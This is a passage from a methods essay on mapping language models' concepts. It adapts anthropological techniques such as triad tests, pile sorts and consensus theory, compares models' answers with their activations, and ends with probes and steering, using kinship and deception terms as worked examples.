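The hit rate is the share of true features that the model accepts, the false-alarm rate is the share of false features that it accepts, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% give a *d*′ of about 2.6. Flan-T5 XXL, one of the best open models, tended to answer "true" too often, so Suresh and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck each of its "true" answers, which raised *d*′ above 3.

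The average number of features per object rose from about 20 to about 700. In the original table, 78% of features belonged to only one object, compared with 5% in the expanded table. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new entries must be wrong. Even a 1% rate of false additions would give each object about 80 features it doesn't have.

They then tested the expanded table on a different kind of data, in which thirty-one students saw a target word and chose which of two other words was more similar to it. The researchers picked 1,424 cases in which the original and expanded tables predicted opposite answers. The original table, for instance, put an accordion closer to a geyser than to a flute. The students' majority choice matched the expanded table in 86.2% of cases.

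This is good evidence that yes-or-no questions recover knowledge that lists miss, at least for concrete objects, but it is weaker evidence for deception. People disagreed on about 40% of the pairs even when the subject was alligators and dogs, and the researchers excluded those pairs when they scored the models. People would probably disagree more often about a feature such as "harms the listener".

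Suresh and colleagues also took their features from people, because models list more than a typical person knows and sometimes invent false properties. Neither problem is a reason to exclude a model's features from a study of its own categories. If a model wrongly treats every bluff as involving money, a description of its categories should include that error.

Many features vary by degrees, so a rating scale suits them better than a plus or a minus. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two large surveys. Some scales were general, such as how good or bad a thing is, or how exciting. Others concerned the senses and the body, such as how much people experience a thing by smell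 or through hand movements.

The models came closest to people on the general scales. GPT-4's ranking of words from bad to good had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, but the correlation was 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, outperformed the text-only models most on scales related to vision.

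Belief and intent are not matters of smell or movement, so ratings of deception might fall in the range where these models, which date from 2023 and early 2024, did well. Xu and colleagues did not test that, and their procedure shows several ways in which ratings can mislead:

- The models at first replied that they had no body and could not experience anything. The researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience", which turned a question about the informant into one about people. "How wrong is a bluff?" and "How wrong do people think a bluff is?" differ in the same way.
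- They set the temperature to 0 and ran each model four times, with the words and scales in a new random order each time. The runs therefore varied mainly because of order, and their agreement says little about how sure a model was of a rating.
- Gemini's ratings of how exciting words are had a correlation of 0.66 with one human survey and 0.15 with another. A single survey can thus make a model look much more human, or much less, than a second one would.
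- Some words got no rating, typically because they might break a content policy or because a model such as PaLM struggled with them. The researchers left these out, which does little damage in a study of everyday words. In a study of harm, the missing words could be the ones that matter most, so refusals to rate need a column of their own.

### Pile sorts and triad tests

Pile sorting, the task that revealed unnamed groups of plants among Tzeltal speakers, doesn't require informants to name any feature. Each pair of items scores 1 if an informant puts them in the same pile and 0 if not. The scores are averaged over all informants to make a *similarity matrix*, a table that shows how alike the items in each pair are. According to Gatewood, people can handle 30 to 50 items written on cards, and 30 to 40 people are enough for a reliable matrix.

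Gatewood advises asking informants why they made each pile. In an example with 19 kinds of fish, one informant puts carp, marlin and shad together only because she knows nothing about them, so the analyst should score them as three separate piles. A model might likewise make a pile of leftovers, or one of words that it associates with refusal. Its explanation can help identify such a pile, but the explanation is also output and may not describe what produced the grouping.

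When a model does the sorting, the prompt lists the words instead of putting them on cards. The model writes out its piles one after another, so an early pile can affect the later ones, and it may drop a word or use it twice. The researcher has to check every sort for missing or repeated words and shuffle the list between runs. A higher temperature may also change the number of piles. If the model makes three piles in one run and twelve in another, the words will look more alike in the first, even if the model used the same distinctions in both.

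Triad tests, like the one that compared the two kinship tables, avoid this problem because every choice has the same form. When an informant picks the odd item out, the remaining pair scores 1. For *n* items, the number of triads is

*n*!/(3!(*n* − 3)!) = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6

Ten items form 120 possible triads, and nineteen form 969. People lose patience quickly, so researchers often use balanced designs, in which every pair of items appears together equally often but not with every possible third item. If each pair appears only once, nineteen items need 57 triads. *Balanced Designs for Triad Tests* (Burton and Nerlove, 1976) tests the reliability of these designs. A model doesn't tire, so a researcher can run the full set and show each triad in all six possible orders. For thirty words, that takes 24,360 questions.

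The following example uses invented answers. A researcher shows a model three of the words "lie", "mislead", "bluff" and "withhold" and asks which one differs most in meaning from the other two. The four words form four triads, and the researcher presents each triad in all six orders.

| Triad | Odd word out in six runs (invented) |
|---|---|
| lie, mislead, bluff | bluff 4, lie 1, mislead 1 |
| lie, mislead, withhold | withhold 5, lie 1 |
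| lie, bluff, withhold | withhold 6 |
| mislead, bluff, withhold | withhold 3, bluff 3 |

Each pair appears in two triads and therefore in 12 runs. "Lie" and "mislead" remain together four times in the first triad, when the model picks "bluff", and five times in the second, when it picks "withhold". Their similarity is 9/12, or 0.75. The same calculation for the other pairs gives this matrix:

| | lie | mislead | bluff | withhold |
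|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie | – | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| mislead | 0.75 | – | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| bluff | 0.58 | 0.33 | – | 0.00 |
| withhold | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | – |

"Withhold" has little similarity to "lie" and "bluff" but some to "mislead". An analyst might explain this with a feature such as "requires a statement", because a person can mislead someone by leaving something out. The matrix doesn't prove that this feature produced the pattern. "Bluff" might differ from "mislead" because it suggests card games.

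The even split in the last triad may be an effect of word order. "Bluff" comes before "withhold" in three of the six orders. If the model picked "bluff" in those three and "withhold" in the others, it was choosing whichever of the two came first, and the 0.33 for "mislead" and "withhold" would not be evidence for the proposed feature. Averaging over all the orders makes a position effect harder to see, so the researcher should keep the individual choices. Wording can matter as much as order, as it did when "my grandfather" replaced "grandfather" in the kinship test.

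### Shared answers and independent informants

Informants disagree, and an anthropologist often doesn't know which of them to believe. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) devised a way to estimate both the culture's shared answers and how well each informant knows them. In their example, tennis players will agree with one another about tennis more than non-players will, because the players know the same answers.

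Their theory makes three assumptions. Every question has one answer that is correct for the whole group, informants answer independently of one another, and each informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. Romney and colleagues call this chance the informant's competence, *D*. An informant who doesn't know guesses among *L* possible answers, so the probability of a correct answer is

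*D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*

With a competence of 0.7 and five possible answers, this comes to 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76.

The investigator can't observe *D* directly but can work it out from agreement. Two informants, *i* and *j*, both know an answer with probability *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them guesses, and they agree with probability 1/*L*. The expected share of matching answers, *m*, is therefore

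*m* = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*, which gives *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = (*Lm* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal answer a long set of true-false questions. Ann and Ben agree on 77% of them, Ann and Cal on 72.5%, and Ben and Cal on 65%. For these pairs, the products of the two competences are 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30, so Ann's competence is 0.9, Ben's is 0.6 and Cal's is 0.5. Ann is right 95% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 75%. If Ann answers "true" and the other two answer "false", the odds favour Ann by 19 to 12, although she is outvoted. Romney and colleagues found that as few as four informants gave good results in familiar domains.

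Treating a hundred runs of one model as a hundred informants breaks the assumption of independence, because the runs share the model's mistakes. Suppose a model's accuracy on a set of true-false questions is no better than chance, but it gives one of the two answers to each question with a probability of 0.95. The more frequent answer is wrong on half the questions. Two runs will agree with a probability of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and the formula will give each a competence of 0.9, or 1 at a temperature of 0.

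In people, consistency can be a sign of knowledge. Romney and colleagues cite Boster's study of the Aguaruna, in which the people who agreed most with others about kinds of manioc also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again. A researcher can make a model as consistent as desired by lowering the temperature, so its consistency is not the same kind of evidence.

Different models make better informants, though they learn from much of the same text and may share defaults, as the free lists showed. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied consensus theory to ten models' answers to World Values Survey questions for ten countries. They gave each model six prompts per country at a temperature of 0 and treated the 60 sets of answers for each country as 60 respondents.

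This version of the theory starts from a matrix of correlations between every pair of respondents. The matrix's first eigenvector describes the main pattern of agreement. A respondent's competence is the size of their entry in that eigenvector, divided by the 99th percentile of all the entries. The shared answers are averages of the respondents' answers, weighted by competence. The strength of the consensus is λ₁/Σλ, the first eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is the share of variation that the main pattern explains.

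The results differed by subject. On religious values, the models' shared answers matched people's on every question in the five more ethnically diverse countries and on 80% in the five less diverse ones. But the models' consensus was stronger than people's, which Pothugunta and Lalor call inflation. On science and technology, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, but their shared answers matched only 36% of people's in the more diverse countries and 48% in the less diverse ones. On happiness and well-being, the models matched few of people's answers and had a weaker consensus.

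The finding of inflation is hard to interpret because the design counts six prompts to one model as six respondents. Answers from the same model aren't independent, so some extra agreement is likely even if the ten models differ as much as people do. The weaker consensus on happiness shows that the design doesn't always produce this result, but not how much of the inflation elsewhere comes from counting each model six times. "Competence" here means closeness to the majority pattern, since a survey of values has no correct answers.

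A fairer count would first combine each model's runs and prompts and treat the model as one informant. Estimates of uncertainty should also treat each model as one informant. Major-Smith and Purzycki, in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, resample people's lists many times to see how much Smith's *S* varies. In a study of nine models, the researcher should resample the nine models, not their hundreds of lists, and the resulting range will often be wide. Consensus theory is not useful in a study of only one model, but repeated runs can show whether the model's answers stay consistent when the wording, order and temperature change.

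## Whether different tests and the model's activations agree

A similarity matrix from a triad test describes how a model answers triads. If pile sorts or ratings produce a different matrix, the researcher has to decide which matrix, if any, describes the model's categories. The researcher can also record the model's activations for the same words and check whether the words group the same way there as in the test results, which anthropologists could not do with their informants.

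### Comparing two similarity matrices

Answers and activations can't be compared directly, because answers are words and activations are lists of numbers. *Representational similarity analysis* avoids this by comparing only the similarities between items. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and two colleagues introduced it in 2008 to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computer models. To apply it to a language model, the researcher makes one similarity matrix from answers and another from activations, then correlates the two matrices over all pairs of items.

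The usual measure of similarity between two activations, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*)/(|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table below lists the similarities from the invented triad test of "lie", "mislead", "bluff" and "withhold" alongside invented cosines for the same words.

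| Pair | Similarity in answers | Similarity in activations |
|---|---|---|
| lie, mislead | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| lie, bluff | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| lie, withhold | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| mislead, bluff | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| mislead, withhold | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| bluff, withhold | 0.00 | 0.40 |

If *x* stands for the answers and *y* for the activations, with means *x̄* = 0.33 and *ȳ* = 0.50, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²) = 0.125/√(0.458 × 0.200) ≈ 0.41

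Both columns put "lie" close to "mislead". They differ most on "mislead" and "withhold", which are the closest pair in the activations but have a low figure in the answers. That figure was partly based on an even split in one triad, so it might be an effect of word order. In that case the activations reflect a similarity that the test missed. But the activations might also be close for a reason unrelated to deception, such as both words being common in legal writing, and the correlation can't show which explanation is right.

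Four words are also too few to rule out chance. They can be assigned to the rows of the activation matrix in 24 ways, and seven of these, including the correct one, give a correlation of at least 0.41. Random assignment would therefore give a correlation this high 29% of the time.

### Three tasks with the same 30 words

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether different tasks give the same picture of a set of concepts. They made three human maps of 30 words, which named 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The first map came from features that Dutch-speaking Belgians had listed and checked, the second from triad comparisons by 18 people in the United States, and the third from ten people's similarity ratings of all 435 pairs on a seven-point scale. They then measured how much of the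 variation in distances between words any two maps shared.

The human maps agreed well despite the differences in task and language. The feature map shared 96% of its variance with the triad map and 84% with the rating map, and the triad and rating maps shared 72%. The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-3, one of the strongest models at the time. GPT-3's rating map shared less than half of its variance with either of the model's other two maps. The researchers suggested that the model might lack a stable conceptual "core" because it computes the meaning of each word from the surrounding text.

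The results could also just mean that GPT-3 was poor at expressing similarity as a number. Its feature and triad maps shared 72% of their variance, as much as the least similar pair of human maps. Those two maps also matched the human ones fairly well, sharing 69% to 89% of the variance, while its rating map shared only 14% to 51%.

The human maps probably agreed partly because of the choice of words. Any task that separates hammers from lizards will give roughly the same map of these 30 words, because the largest distances are between the two groups. A set containing only kinds of deception would be a harder test for people too.

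No published study appears to have repeated this three-task comparison on newer models. The closest, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), used only triads, so it can't show whether a model's answers agree across tasks. It collected 35,000 triad judgements from each of 77 open models and compared the resulting maps with human ones. Models post-trained to follow instructions had the more human-like maps. The study also tested GPT-5.4, whose map was less human-like than those of some open models with much lower scores on standard benchmarks. So a more capable model doesn't necessarily organize concepts more as people do.

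Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, kept the task the same and varied the context. They gave LLaMA3-70B a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. Each prompt began with between 1 and 120 examples of other descriptions paired with their words. The researchers then compared the similarity matrices of the activations across these contexts. The matrix for 120 examples had a correlation of 0.80 with the matrix for one example and 0.97 with the matrix for 24 examples. This is evidence that a model's concepts don't shift with every change in the surrounding text, though they may still shift with the task.

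### Answers and activations for 5,000 nouns

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far between models' answers and their activations. Eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did two tasks using 5,000 common English nouns, for more than 17.5 million trials in total.

In the forced-choice task, the model saw a noun with up to 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. For each noun, the researchers divided the other 4,999 into 313 groups, so that the model compared it with every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model saw only the noun and wrote five words that came to mind. The researchers ran this task 126 times per noun. Both tasks gave a little over 600 responses for each noun.

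Two nouns counted as similar if the model gave similar responses to both. "Dog" and "wolf" would be similar if each led the model to choose "fur" and "pack", for example, even if it never chose one for the other. Before comparing the responses, the researchers weighted them by how much more often response *j* occurred with noun *i* than chance would predict:

weight(*i*, *j*) = max(0, log[*P*(*i*, *j*)/(*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*))])

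A response that the model gives to almost every noun therefore counts for little.

To get the activations, they placed each noun in 50 ordinary sentences, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" and in the instructions for each of the two tasks. They calculated cosines at every layer after subtracting the average activation, because activations otherwise tend to point in much the same direction, which makes all words look alike. The table shows the mean correlations with a model's activations across all models, layers and contexts.

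| Source of the similarity matrix | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced-choice answers | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older program that gives each word one fixed list of numbers | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, a language model from 2018 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 means that the forced-choice answers account for about 18% of the variation in similarity between activations (0.43² ≈ 0.18). Free association accounts for about 3%. A model's own free associations matched its activations slightly less closely than FastText did, even though FastText is unrelated to the model.

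Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two tasks distribute responses. Forced choice makes the model compare each noun with every other, including those it would never produce unprompted. In free association the model can answer with any word, but it tends to repeat itself. The 630 responses to a noun contained only about 22 different words on average, so many pairs of nouns share few responses on which to compare them.

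The match also depended on the context the activations came from. The mean correlation for forced choice was 0.46 with activations from the task instructions and 0.35 with those from ordinary sentences. The best-matching layer was about 30% of the way up the model in contexts that focused on the word, and about 72% of the way up in ordinary sentences.

#### What the answers add

If other models' activations are as good a guide as the figure of 0.74 suggests, a model's answers may reveal only what all models have in common. To check, the researchers used 4,000 of the nouns to fit a formula that predicted how similar two nouns' activations would be from FastText, BERT and the other models' activations. They then tested the formula on the remaining 1,000 nouns.

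This formula explained 56.9% of the variance (*R*² = 0.569). Adding the model's own answers from both tasks raised *R*² to 0.587, with almost all of the gain coming from forced choice. The answers therefore contain some information specific to the model, but on average it explains less than two additional percentage points of the variance. Data from seven other models are more informative about how a model's activations arrange common nouns than the model's own answers are.

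The gain also depends on how the researcher measures similarity. When they did not subtract the average activation, *R*² rose only from 0.493 to 0.503. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out more generally that a chosen measure is not guaranteed in advance to correspond to psychologically meaningful structure.

Forced choice did better than free association in 20 of 21 categories of noun, and the two tied on nouns of quantity. Its lead was largest for abstract nouns, at 0.32 for nouns of cognition and 0.29 for feelings, compared with 0.15 for animals and 0.10 for food. This is encouraging for a study of harm or deception, which are also abstract. But because free association did poorly, the lead shows only that forced choice is the better of the two tests for such words, not that it is a good one.

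The study covers only common nouns, but "deceive", "harm" and "refuse" are also verbs. A study of refusal would also need to use whole requests. The results are correlations, so they don't show that the similarities in the activations cause the model's choices.

#### A matrix for moral concepts

No one seems to have made the same comparison for harm, and the closest work covers only activations. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral concerns, including care versus harm and fairness versus cheating, to find a direction that separated sentences about that concern from neutral ones. The mean cosine between the directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts. The six directions in the small models studied were therefore distinct but related.

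The six concerns come from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that groups care with fairness and liberty, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. The directions showed no sign of this division, and the most consistent pair was care and sanctity. But six items can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten chance of being a coincidence. As with the four words above, the matrix was too small to test the grouping, and a study of harm needs dozens of items.

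### Distinctions that a test misses

When a model's answers and activations disagree, the test may be at fault. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on how people read. The stories in each pair were almost identical, but in one, an earlier passage made a later sentence incoherent. For instance, Mary orders a cheeseburger after being described as a vegetarian.

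The researchers trained probes on the activations of six models at the end of the critical sentence. The probes distinguished incoherent stories from coherent ones with 80% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model. When the models rated coherence on a scale from 1 to 7, several gave the two kinds of story almost the same ratings. Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent didn't help.

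Timing may be part of the explanation, since the probes' accuracy was only 60% to 82% at the end of the story, when the model had to give its rating. The comparison also favoured the probes, because the researchers had trained them on labelled examples and applied them to the right sentence. de Langis and colleagues add that the probes may have detected that the sentence was unexpected, as a good plot twist also is, rather than incoherent.

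*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small Llama models could find parallel phrases in Latin sermons. Probes on the activations scored 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but the models scored only about 0.17 when asked directly. This gap may not be evidence of hidden knowledge, because a program that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. Parallel phrases tend to be close together, so the probes may mostly have picked up position. The researchers removed that cue when they questioned the models by shuffling the phrases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 when asked directly about the shuffled phrases, so a small model's poor answers don't show what a stronger model can report.

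Two tests of behaviour can also disagree with each other. In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) tested models on kinship terms in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. Hindi, for example, has different words for a father's elder brother (*tau*) and his younger brother (*chacha*). Models had to write a birthday greeting or a wedding invitation to a relative whom the prompt described exactly. Two of the models also had to pick the right term for each relative from four options.

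| Model | Picks the right term | Writes the right term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.67% | 36.00% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.92% | 24.24% |

When GPT-OSS-120B wrote to a mother's mother in Hindi, it used *dadiji*, the word for a father's mother. It made the same substitution in Korean. An analyst building a feature table from these messages would have no reason to include a column for the mother's or father's side of the family, but might well include one if they used the multiple-choice answers instead.

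However, the multiple-choice test may overstate what the models know, because the wrong options were not chosen to be close to the right one and a model could sometimes find the answer by elimination. The written test was also harsh in places. Llama-3.3-70B wrote none of its 162 Korean messages in Korean script, and all of them counted as wrong. It scored 100 percentage points higher on multiple choice than on writing in Korean, compared with 37 points higher in Hindi and 21 in Tamil. Pardasani and Singh therefore describe the result as a gap between test formats, not as proof that the models know the words.

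### Choosing a test for harm or deception

Forced choice is the best-supported starting point for mapping a model's concept of deception. It also requires only 240 questions for a set of 60 words, because the researcher compares each word with the other 59 in four groups of up to 16. To check that the results don't depend on which words appeared together, the researcher can repeat this with ten different groupings, for a total of 2,400 questions.

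All the words should come from the domain. If the list mixes "bluff" and "mislead" with "banana", the tests will agree because the unrelated words are easy to separate, as they were with hammers and lizards. The answer options also need to be close enough in meaning that the model can't succeed by elimination. For example, testing whether it distinguishes lying from misleading with a true statement requires offering both as answers to the same case.

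Ratings are riskier because a model may give two plans the same score for harmfulness and still distinguish them, as the story ratings suggest. It is better to show the model two plans that differ in one respect, such as whether the person affected has consented, and ask which is more harmful. The researcher should ask twice, swapping the order of the plans.

A test in which the model writes freely is still needed to show which distinctions it makes without a list in front of it. Suppose a model picks "misleading by omission" from a set of options but calls every such case a "lie" in its own prose. The feature table for its choices then needs a column that the table for its writing doesn't. The table based on its writing is the one to use for predicting what it will write, but a search for distinctions in its activations is better started from the table based on its choices. Neither table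 predicts whether the model will help with the plan, which requires a separate test.

When activations are available, the researcher should record them for the same items the tests use and include other models' activations as a baseline. Without that baseline, a good match between the tests and the activations might show only what most language models have in common. Outsiders can't see the activations of many commercial models. Forced choice is a substitute in those cases, but its average correlation with activations, 0.43 on common nouns, is too low to treat the map it produces as a map of the activations.

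## How semantic features are sought in activations

A similarity matrix can show that a model's activations for "father" and "uncle" are close together, but not which distinctions separate them from "mother" and "aunt". To find those distinctions, a researcher can match each part of a componential analysis to something measurable in the activations.

| Componential analysis | Counterpart in activations | Example |
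|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | Groups of prompts that match except for the word or case under study | "My father phoned" and "My mother phoned" |
| Semantic feature | A candidate direction | A line along which male and female relatives differ |
| Feature table | A prediction about how activations differ | "Father" differs from "mother" as "son" differs from "daughter" |
| Check on new cases | Prompts left out of the search for the direction | "Uncle" and "aunt" |

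### French kinship terms

An early direct test used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Tanguy, Fabre and colleagues (2024), in *Le sens de la famille*, described 25 French kinship nouns with five features modelled on Goodenough's: sex, the number of steps up the family tree, the number of steps down, a sibling link and a marriage link. *Oncle* covers both a parent's brother and the husband of a parent's sister, so its marriage value is 0.5.

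The researchers trained embeddings on five collections of French text. French articles and adjectives often reveal a noun's gender, so the researchers first reduced each of these words to a single form and replaced every name with the same placeholder. For each of the 300 noun pairs, they used the differences in the five features to predict the cosine similarity of the two nouns' embeddings.

| Texts | Variation explained by the five features | Feature whose removal did most damage |
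|---|---|---|
| *Le Monde* | 38% | Marriage |
| Wikipedia | 36% | Sex |
| Scholarly articles | 30% | Sex |
| Novels | 24% | Steps up |
| Web pages | 11% | Marriage |

Every feature contributed to the variation in every collection, so distinctions that anthropologists drew from genealogies also appear in ordinary French. But most of the variation had other sources. For example, *fille* means both "daughter" and "girl", which tended to separate it from *fils* ("son").

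The study measured only the distances between words. Two pairs of words can be equally far apart and still differ in unrelated ways, so its results don't show whether "father" differs from "mother" in the same way that "son" differs from "daughter". Testing that requires comparing the direction of the difference in each pair.

### Mean differences and probes

The simplest candidate direction is the difference between two averages:

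*d* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

Here *μ*⁺ is the average activation for prompts that have the semantic feature, and *μ*⁻ is the average for prompts that lack it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the prompts come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the prompts in each pair share. For the pair "My father phoned on Sunday" and "My mother phoned on Sunday", it removes most of the effect of the phone call and the day.

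A linear probe also produces a direction. The usual kind, logistic regression, takes an activation *x* and computes the probability that it belongs to the first group:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is close to 1 for one group and close to 0 for the other. The weights form a direction, which may differ from *d*. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.98 or 0.99 between the two directions for compassion. For honesty it was 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, whose honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

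An invented example shows why the difference between group averages, *d*, and the probe direction, *w*, diverge. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and male and female relatives differ by 3 on average in each, so *d* = (3, 3). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 9, perhaps because it also depends on how formal the sentence is, and the second has a variance of 1. If the two numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, the best linear probe divides each difference by the variance of that number, which gives *w* = (0.33, 3), with a cosine of 0.78 to *d*. Sorting relatives by their position along *d* gets 83% right, compared with 94% along *w*.

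The probe does better because it almost ignores the first number, even though sex changes both numbers equally. This helps tell the groups apart, but someone who wants to change the relative's sex should change both numbers. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) makes a similar argument against logistic regression. In its experiments on true and false statements, mean differences classified about as accurately as other probes and influenced the models' outputs more.

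*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a family of directions between the probe and *d*, controlled by one setting, *λ*. In the example, *λ* is added to both variances before dividing. The result is the probe when *λ* is 0 and approaches *d* as *λ* grows.

Cosines can also compare the directions for two semantic features. If the directions for sex and generation have a cosine of 0.5, moving an activation one unit along the first moves it half a unit along the second. Such overlap may cause mistakes. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that models trained on an artificial command language made more errors in combining concepts when the angles between their directions were smaller.

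### Testing whether features add

A feature table makes a stronger prediction than a single direction does. In the additive model, the activation for a word is an average plus one vector for each of its features:

*x*(word) = *m* + Σ *f*ₖ(word) *v*ₖ + error

Here *m* is the average activation for the whole set, *f*ₖ is the table's entry for feature *k* (+1 or −1), and *v*ₖ is that feature's vector. With *s* for sex and *g* for generation, and no error, "father" is *m* + *s* + *g*, "mother" is *m* − *s* + *g*, "son" is *m* + *s* − *g* and "daughter" is *m* − *s* − *g*. It follows that

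father − mother = son − daughter = 2*s*

The following invented activations come close to this without quite matching it.

| Word | Activation |
|---|---|
| father | (5, 5, 4) |
| mother | (1, 5, 2) |
| son | (5, 1, 2) |
| daughter | (1, 1, 4) |

"Father" minus "mother" is (4, 0, 2), and "son" minus "daughter" is (4, 0, −2). The cosine between these differences is 0.6, where perfect addition would give 1. To measure the departure, the researcher splits the variation among the four words into three parts:

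- sex: (father − mother + son − daughter)/4 = (2, 0, 0)
- generation: (father + mother − son − daughter)/4 = (0, 2, 0)
- remainder: (father − mother − son + daughter)/4 = (0, 0, 1)

The squared lengths of the sex, generation and remainder parts are 4, 4 and 1, so sex and generation together account for 8/9 of the variation, or 89%. Four unrelated words would have about a third of their variation in each part on average, so the 89% should be compared with 67% rather than zero.

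The remainder is high for "father" and "daughter" and low for "mother" and "son", which matches the odd column from Burling's problem. An analyst can distinguish this column from sex by examining activations, but not by examining word use. If a model represented generation and the odd column but not sex, "father" minus "mother" and "son" minus "daughter" would point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. In this example, sex has four times the weight of the odd column.

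There is a theoretical reason to expect features to add, at least in word embeddings. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, assume that each word is a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, and that each attribute independently affects which words occur together. The chance that words *i* and *j* occur together, relative to their separate frequencies, is then a product with one factor for each attribute. Its logarithm is a sum:

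log[*P*(*i*, *j*)/(*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*))] = Σ log *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Embeddings that reproduce this sum add exactly. The assumption suits a paradigm, in which features cross freely, better than a tree.

A language model's activations also contain information besides meaning, such as spelling and grammar. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested sums such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" in Llama-2-7B. The result was closest to the right word (here "Beijing") 47% of the time with raw activations, and 80% of the time when they first transformed the activations using the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. (An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier positions.) The transformation also helped with pairs of family words such as "uncle" and "aunt". A poor fit in raw activations is therefore weak evidence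 against a feature table.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, came closer to testing a whole table. They took 2,458 sentences from dialogues, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts such as "location" and "genre", and averaged the embeddings for each of the 90 combinations that occurred. They then left out one combination at a time, estimated a vector for each concept from the rest, and added the vectors to predict the missing embedding. For Llama-2, the prediction had an average cosine of 0.94 with the real embedding. The average was still 0.82 when the table's rows were shuffled, so most of the similarity did not come from the concepts. The gap was wider on a stricter measure, with the real embedding among the five nearest to the prediction 52% of the time for the correct table and 5% for the shuffled one.

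The share of variation that an additive model explains also depends on the language model. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) reports that an additive model explained 32% of the variation in text representations from a small GPT-2, 38% from a larger one and 48% from LLaMA-3.2 1B. The texts combined four attributes independently, so correlations between the attributes can't account for the rest. A feature table for deception will probably also leave much of the variation unexplained, even if its features are the right ones.

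### Steering

A successful probe shows that activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. A probe might read the first letter of "father" from an activation, even though that letter does not affect whether the model writes "he" next.

Steering tests whether the model uses the information. With *r* as a direction of length 1, there are two common ways to change an activation:

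- adding the direction: *x*′ = *x* + *αr*
- removing the direction: *x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

The number *α* sets how far to push the activation. In the four-word example, the direction for sex is (1, 0, 0). Adding it with *α* = −4 changes "father" from (5, 5, 4) to (1, 5, 4), which is close to "mother" but still has the wrong third number. Removing the direction from "father" gives (0, 5, 4), which is further to the female side than "mother" rather than neutral, because the female value of the first number is 1 and the average is 3. Moving the activation to the average instead of to zero avoids this.

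Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested reading and steering together in four models. They looked for directions that show what a thing belongs to, such as France for Paris or athletes for a golfer. To steer a model, they gave it the prompt "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany. They counted this as a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

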